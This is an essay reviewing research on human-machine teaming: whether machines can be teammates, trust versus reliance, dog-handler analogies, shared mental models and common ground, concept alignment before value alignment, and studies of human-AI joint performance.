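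The case for calling machines teammates doesn't require them to be like people. Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, cite a 2021 report in which the US National Academies argued that team members needn't be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. Members of human teams, such as a consultant and a student nurse, aren't equal either. Xu and Gao want a person to lead the team and keep the final say. Treating machines as teammates lets designers draw on more than thirty years of research on how people work together. McCarthy adds that designers should plan for people's habit of treating machines socially.

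These are good reasons for designers to ask what a good colleague would do at a given point, and they can do so without believing that the machine is a colleague. In 1985 David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, suggested avoiding the dispute by treating people and machines as one "joint cognitive system" and measuring how well the whole system performs. McCarthy largely adopts this approach. It helps with design, but someone still has to be accountable when the system performs badly.

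### What Groom and Nass expected of a teammate

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots couldn't be teammates. By McCarthy's account, they expected the members of a team to do six things:

- share mental models
- share a common goal
- put the group's needs before their own
- see depending on one another as a good thing
- know their roles and fulfil them
- trust one another

The list is strict even for people, since many surgeons don't see depending on others as a good thing. Several researchers whom McCarthy cites see no reason why machines couldn't meet all six requirements one day. Machines may meet some of them, such as knowing one's role, just by becoming more capable. Putting the group's needs first is harder to judge, because a machine without needs has nothing to give up. We could say that it meets this requirement perfectly or that the requirement doesn't apply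 to it, and making the machine more capable wouldn't settle which is right.

### Trust and vulnerability

Greenberg and Marble object to comparing living species directly with technology. They call this a "false equivalence" because it suggests that a machine could replace a person, as if the person were a part with an input and an output. They dislike the phrase "the human" for the same reason, and write "person-machine teaming" instead. Unlike other people, machines so far do not recognise people as persons.

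Greenberg and Marble argue that when engineers carry words such as "trust", "autonomy" and "ethics" over from human teams to machines, they lose the idea of vulnerability, or being open to harm. Between people, trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to what they do. This trust rests on the person's ability, goodwill and integrity, which is why people often go on trusting an honest colleague who has made a mistake. A machine has no goodwill or integrity of its own, which leaves only ability, and in a machine that amounts to little more than reliability. They would therefore rather talk about reliance, and ask whether people think a machine is as reliable as it has proved to be.

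Autonomy changes too, since an autonomous person makes decisions about her own life, whereas a machine's autonomy is a privilege that people grant after enough tests. "Ethics" in AI mostly means rules for the people who build and use machines. Greenberg and Marble also want machines to recognise how people get hurt, and mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger at a tournament in Moscow.

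Greenberg and Marble make an especially useful criticism of experiments on trust. In one study, participants reported more trust in a robot that they controlled. But if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can control them, this study measured something else. To come closer to measuring trust in this sense, Greenberg and Marble built a virtual-reality game in which a person and a robot have to cooperate to escape from a room. At some points, the robot can either save the person from a fall or betray them.

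They are less convincing when they argue that a machine that works 99.9 per cent of the time may damage trust. They reason that 999 successes teach people to expect success, and one failure can quickly undo that expectation, while people who have seen occasional failures carry on. But in experiments on learning, a habit fades after the rewards stop altogether, which is different from missing one. People who keep trusting a machine through a long run of failures may also be wrong to do so. Their practical advice, to tell people when and how the machine will fail, doesn't depend on this argument.

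It is also unclear whether a teammate has to be vulnerable in the way the rest of the team is. A pilot trusts an air traffic controller even though she isn't in danger when the plane is. Greenberg and Marble could answer that she would have to live with a crash and might lose her job over it. That seems right, but it suggests that being answerable matters more than being at risk. A machine could then fall short as a teammate for the reason Leighton gave, that it doesn't treat what it says as its own commitment.

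### The person as a component

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) link the treatment of people as parts to cybernetics. They studied calls for research proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023, using a collection of 7,187 documents. In their view, the department's plans for human-machine teaming continue a "cybernetic imaginary" in which the person is the "machine in the middle" of a larger system.

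Some of the wording supports them. According to a 2019 call, AI systems have made little progress in understanding "the most important component of the environments in which they operate: humans". A 2020 call is for software that estimates how someone feels from a camera on her own head, which doesn't film her face, whereas a human colleague would probably ask her.

Calls for proposals record what officials hope for, so they can't show how soldiers and machines actually work together. Describing people as components also doesn't have to harm them. Craik discovered something about gunners by describing them as a chain of links. But Widder and colleagues also found a change in whom the research was meant to help. In 2016, a call for research on the brain included interfaces between brains and machines that would help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the interfaces were meant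 to connect fighters with AI systems. This supports Jordan's worry about describing people in engineers' terms, since the later descriptions leave out what the injured person needs.

### Dogs and their handlers

McCarthy reports that some researchers prefer teams of people and animals as a model for human-machine teams, because a working dog is neither fully a tool nor fully a colleague. People use search dogs for their sense of smell and don't want them to imitate a person.

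Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, applies the comparison to soldiers who work with AI systems whose inner workings they can't see. He thinks they should regard themselves as handlers instead of users. A dog handler doesn't need to know how the dog's brain works, but she has a feel for when the dog is about to misbehave. To get the same feel for a machine, Wood says, handlers should be present while it is in training, try to trick it into mistakes, and help to work out what went wrong after each mission. He also holds handlers responsible for what follows when they let the machine act on its own, because that decision is theirs.

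Wood also divides trust into four kinds, using a scheme from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A targeting system that holds back when civilians are near may hit fewer targets, which makes it less reliable at striking but more ethical. Wood thinks even a system whose inner workings nobody can see could earn every kind of trust except sincerity. Dogs can show sincerity, but it isn't clear how a machine could.

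The weak point in this proposal is familiarity. Wood notes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but aren't always as good at predicting what the animals will do. A handler could likewise grow more confident about a machine without getting better at predicting what it will do. Dogs also change slowly, whereas developers can replace the model inside a machine overnight, and the handler's feel for the old model may then mislead them.

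Wood himself lists other differences. A fault in one AI system can spread through a network to many machines, and enemies can corrupt the data an AI system learns from. Handlers can become too attached to a robot, like the bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Wood suggests letting the same AI move from one robot body to another, so that soldiers can keep their partner when a robot is lost.

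The comparison with dogs also shows how little a team may need to share. A search dog doesn't know what an earthquake is, and its handler can't smell what it smells, but they work well together because they agree on what counts as a find and what happens next.

### Mental models and common ground

People who study teams often describe what the members share as a mental model. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and what to expect of one another. In a clinic, the task model includes the fact that a rash with a fever can be an emergency, and the team model includes the fact that the nurse can look at the patient's skin but the chatbot can't.

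A related idea is common ground, which Lynn, Latiff and colleagues (2024) define as a team's matching knowledge, beliefs and assumptions about its objectives, situation and abilities. On the usual account, the members must also know that they have these in common. Suppose a sergeant works with a machine that can drive a small robot, and both have the information that the back door of a building is broken. If the sergeant doesn't know that the machine has this information too, she may send a soldier to guard the door when the robot is already guarding it.

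In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out four requirements for joint activity, in which each party's actions depend on what the others do.

1. *A basic compact.* The parties agree to work together and to tell one another if they can no longer do their part.
2. *Mutual predictability.* Each can anticipate what the others will do well enough to plan around it.
3. *Mutual directability.* Each can get the others to change what they are doing when the situation changes.
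4. *Common ground.* The parties keep checking that they understand the situation alike, and repair the understanding when it breaks down.

A machine can be predictable without agreeing to anything, so the compact is the hardest of these requirements for it to meet. Directability raises a different problem, which is that the operator may direct the machine much more than the machine directs the operator. Greenberg and Marble quote design guidelines that have this effect, though they are sensible: the operator can always redirect or override the machine, and the machine never takes over command. The machine might still be able to warn the sergeant that her plan won't work, and without such warnings the team would lose much of the benefit of having the machine.

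Klein's list doesn't mention concepts, but Lynn and colleagues think it will ultimately have to depend on them. They say that people build common ground by shaping one another's concepts as they talk, as an instructor does with a student, while a machine mostly displays its state. They therefore want machines whose concepts are as flexible as human ones, so that a machine could, for instance, blend two concepts into a new one or sort the same things differently in a different situation. That might well improve a team that has to discuss unfamiliar problems, but the dog and its handler are a reason to doubt that every team needs it.

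### "Secure the building"

Even people who speak the same language can misunderstand an order. In an old American military joke, each branch is told to secure a building. The navy turns off the lights and locks the doors, the army posts guards, the marines storm it, and the air force takes out a lease with an option to buy.

Suppose the sergeant gives it to the machine, wanting the building and everyone in it kept safe from attack. The table lists four ways the machine might fail and which of the four kinds of sharing is missing in each.

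| What the machine does | What it doesn't share with the sergeant |
|---|---|
| It locks the doors and reports "secure", because its concept SECURE refers to locking | Reference |
| It explains the order correctly, but doesn't withdraw its report when a camera shows someone climbing in | Role in thought |
| Its typical example of a secured building is an empty warehouse, so it bars the fire exit of a crowded clinic | Conception |
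| It guards the building well, then leaves to recharge and tells nobody | Place in a practice |

It may be hard to tell from one mistake which kind of sharing is missing. A social externalist could say that the machine that locks the doors got the word "secure" from the army, so its concept refers to what the army means and only its conception is wrong. Correcting the machine, as the doctor corrected Burge's patient, is one way to find out. If it then treats its earlier report as a mistake, the externalist is probably right. The machine that leaves to recharge breaks Klein's compact. A human guard who did the same could be prosecuted, but nobody would think of prosecuting the machine.

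Other failures have nothing to do with concepts. If the sergeant points vaguely and the machine guards the building next door, they may share every concept in the order but lack common ground about which building she meant. If a lock jams, the order fails for a mechanical reason. Success can also hide a difference in concepts. If the warehouse is empty, locking the doors may be all the order requires, and the sergeant would have no reason to suspect that the machine's concept was narrower than hers.

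Armies have ways of finding this out in advance. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers for the US Army, describe two kinds of briefing. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's aim. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission, much as a learner does in Pask's teachback. During the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, American units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and in the confusion an American aircraft attacked a unit of Marines.

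The sergeant would learn very little about a language model from a confirmation brief, because the model can paraphrase almost any order. A back brief would be more useful, because if the model planned to bar all the exits, she would see the misunderstanding while people could still get out. Madison and colleagues warn that the workings of an AI system may be impossible to follow, whereas a person can explain the analysis behind a decision. So the sergeant should also change the details and ask again. If she tells the model that there are patients upstairs and the plan stays the same, she will know that their presence makes no difference to it, which she could not have learned from a restatement of the order.

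### Whether concepts come before values

Many researchers want AI systems to act on human values, a goal known as value alignment. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to align their concepts first. They illustrate this with a well-known finding about children. If an adult pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, a young child will think the tall glass has more juice. The adult and the child may both want everyone to get the same amount but still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept VOLUME.

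Rane and colleagues' examples from AI are more complicated than they suggest. One is a program that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, but its makers had deliberately trained it on misleading pictures to test a method of explaining its decisions. Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They say the car had no concept of people crossing the road away from a crossing, but investigators also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Either a better concept or a better arrangement between the driver and the car might have saved the pedestrian.

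Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) express the argument mathematically in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a caretaker takes the long way to a yard, passing a side door that would have saved her a minute. A machine that assumes she knows the door is an exit will conclude that she dislikes using it, when she may have thought it was a cupboard.

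Suppose there is an even chance that she has recognised the exit, and that one person in ten dislikes side doors. She will take the long way if she hasn't recognised the exit (probability 0.5) or if she has recognised it but dislikes side doors (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), giving a total probability of 0.55. People who dislike side doors always take the long way, so if she does, the probability that she dislikes them is 0.1/0.55, or about 18 per cent. The machine that did not account for how she saw the door would have calculated 100 per cent.

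The 2023 paper's remedy is for the machine to work out a person's concepts and values together, as in this calculation. An experiment with human participants suggested that people do much the same when they watch someone act. But some of what the paper counts as a difference in concepts may be an ordinary difference in belief. For example, the caretaker has the concept DOOR and is only wrong about this door.

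The 2024 paper proposes several ways of bringing human and machine concepts closer together. Researchers can compare the internal representations of people and machines, or probe a model for a particular concept. Developers can train models on images, sounds and a robot's own movements as well as text. Research on children could set a standard for each concept. For an apple, the standard might be recognising one, knowing what it is like to hold and bite one, and using the word correctly. Machines should also be able to adjust their concepts in conversation, as people do when one is thinking of a red apple and the other of a green one. Rane and colleagues point out that training on human feedback rewards what a model does, so it may not give the model human concepts.

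These methods seem worthwhile, but the claim that concepts must come *first* is too strong. Parents sharing out juice among small children use identical glasses because they know how the children will judge the amounts. They understand the children's concepts without giving up their own. In the 2023 calculation, too, the machine needs an accurate account of how the caretaker sees the door, but it doesn't have to see the door that way itself. Values also help to decide which concepts a team needs. Someone who doesn't care about the people inside a building has little use for a concept of SECURE that includes them. People also disagree with one another about concepts, so there is no single human set for a machine to match. Rane and colleagues' own goal is that talking to a machine should work as well as talking to a person, which allows for such disagreement because people are used to clearing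 up misunderstandings.

### Whether people and machines do better together

In an experiment that Greenberg and Marble describe, James Walliser and colleagues had participants work with either a person or an autonomous system. Some were to collaborate with this partner as a teammate, and others were to direct it like a tool. Those with a teammate sent significantly more messages about the task, and sent as many to the machine as to a person. But participants acknowledged messages, or commented on how things were going, only when their partner was human. So calling a machine a teammate changes how people behave towards it in some ways, though it can't have changed this machine's concepts.

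McCarthy reports one case in which people and machines together did better than either alone. In a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues, chemists trying to identify compounds with certain properties were right about 66 per cent of the time and a machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's choice of data, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. If a chemist and a machine with their separate scores made unrelated mistakes, and someone always knew which of them to believe, they would fail only when both were wrong, about 10 per cent of the time (0.34 × 0.28). Most of the possible gain therefore depends on knowing which of them to believe in each case.

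In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks went better. Working together also tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

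A team can do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 out of 100 patients correctly, and a program 90. The doctor sees the program's answers and overrules 20 of them, replacing 15 right answers with wrong ones and 5 wrong answers with right ones. The team then diagnoses 90 − 15 + 5 = 80 patients correctly.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, but later ones fit the same pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnoses with the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. AI helped more with a creative task in a 2025 field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 employees to develop product ideas, and found that individuals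 with AI did as well as pairs without it. They called the AI a "cybernetic teammate". If the pattern holds, better models will make it harder for a person to add anything to a diagnosis, unless she knows where the model is weak.

None of these experiments tested whether the people and the machines had the same concepts. The doctors in the trial might have shared every relevant concept with GPT-4 and still not known when to believe it. A doctor could also learn from experience to ignore a program's diagnoses for patients with dark skin without knowing anything about the program's concept of a rash.

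### Coordination without shared concepts

Smooth cooperation isn't enough to show that two parties share concepts. Drivers coordinate well with traffic lights, some of which respond to cars through sensors in the road, but nobody thinks a traffic light has the concept CAR. We need to see whether the two parties can still cooperate in a situation that is new to both, and whether each can correct the other's mistakes.

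The most interesting evidence of this kind comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts and kept those that seemed to go beyond what human players know. They then tried to teach these concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions, on which all four did better.

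This result comes closer to showing a shared concept than any of the results on joint performance. The players solved the new positions without the machine, so they must have learned something from working with it. The usual direction of learning was also reversed, since people were learning a concept from a machine that hadn't learned it from people.

But four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A player might also have learned a different lesson that happened to fit the same positions, such as to look harder at quiet moves, much as Wittgenstein's pupil found a different rule that fitted the same numbers. Schut and colleagues could test this by asking the grandmasters to make up new positions that they think illustrate a concept, then checking whether the same pattern becomes active inside AlphaZero. They could then change one piece in each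 position so that the player thinks the idea no longer works, and see whether the pattern disappears.
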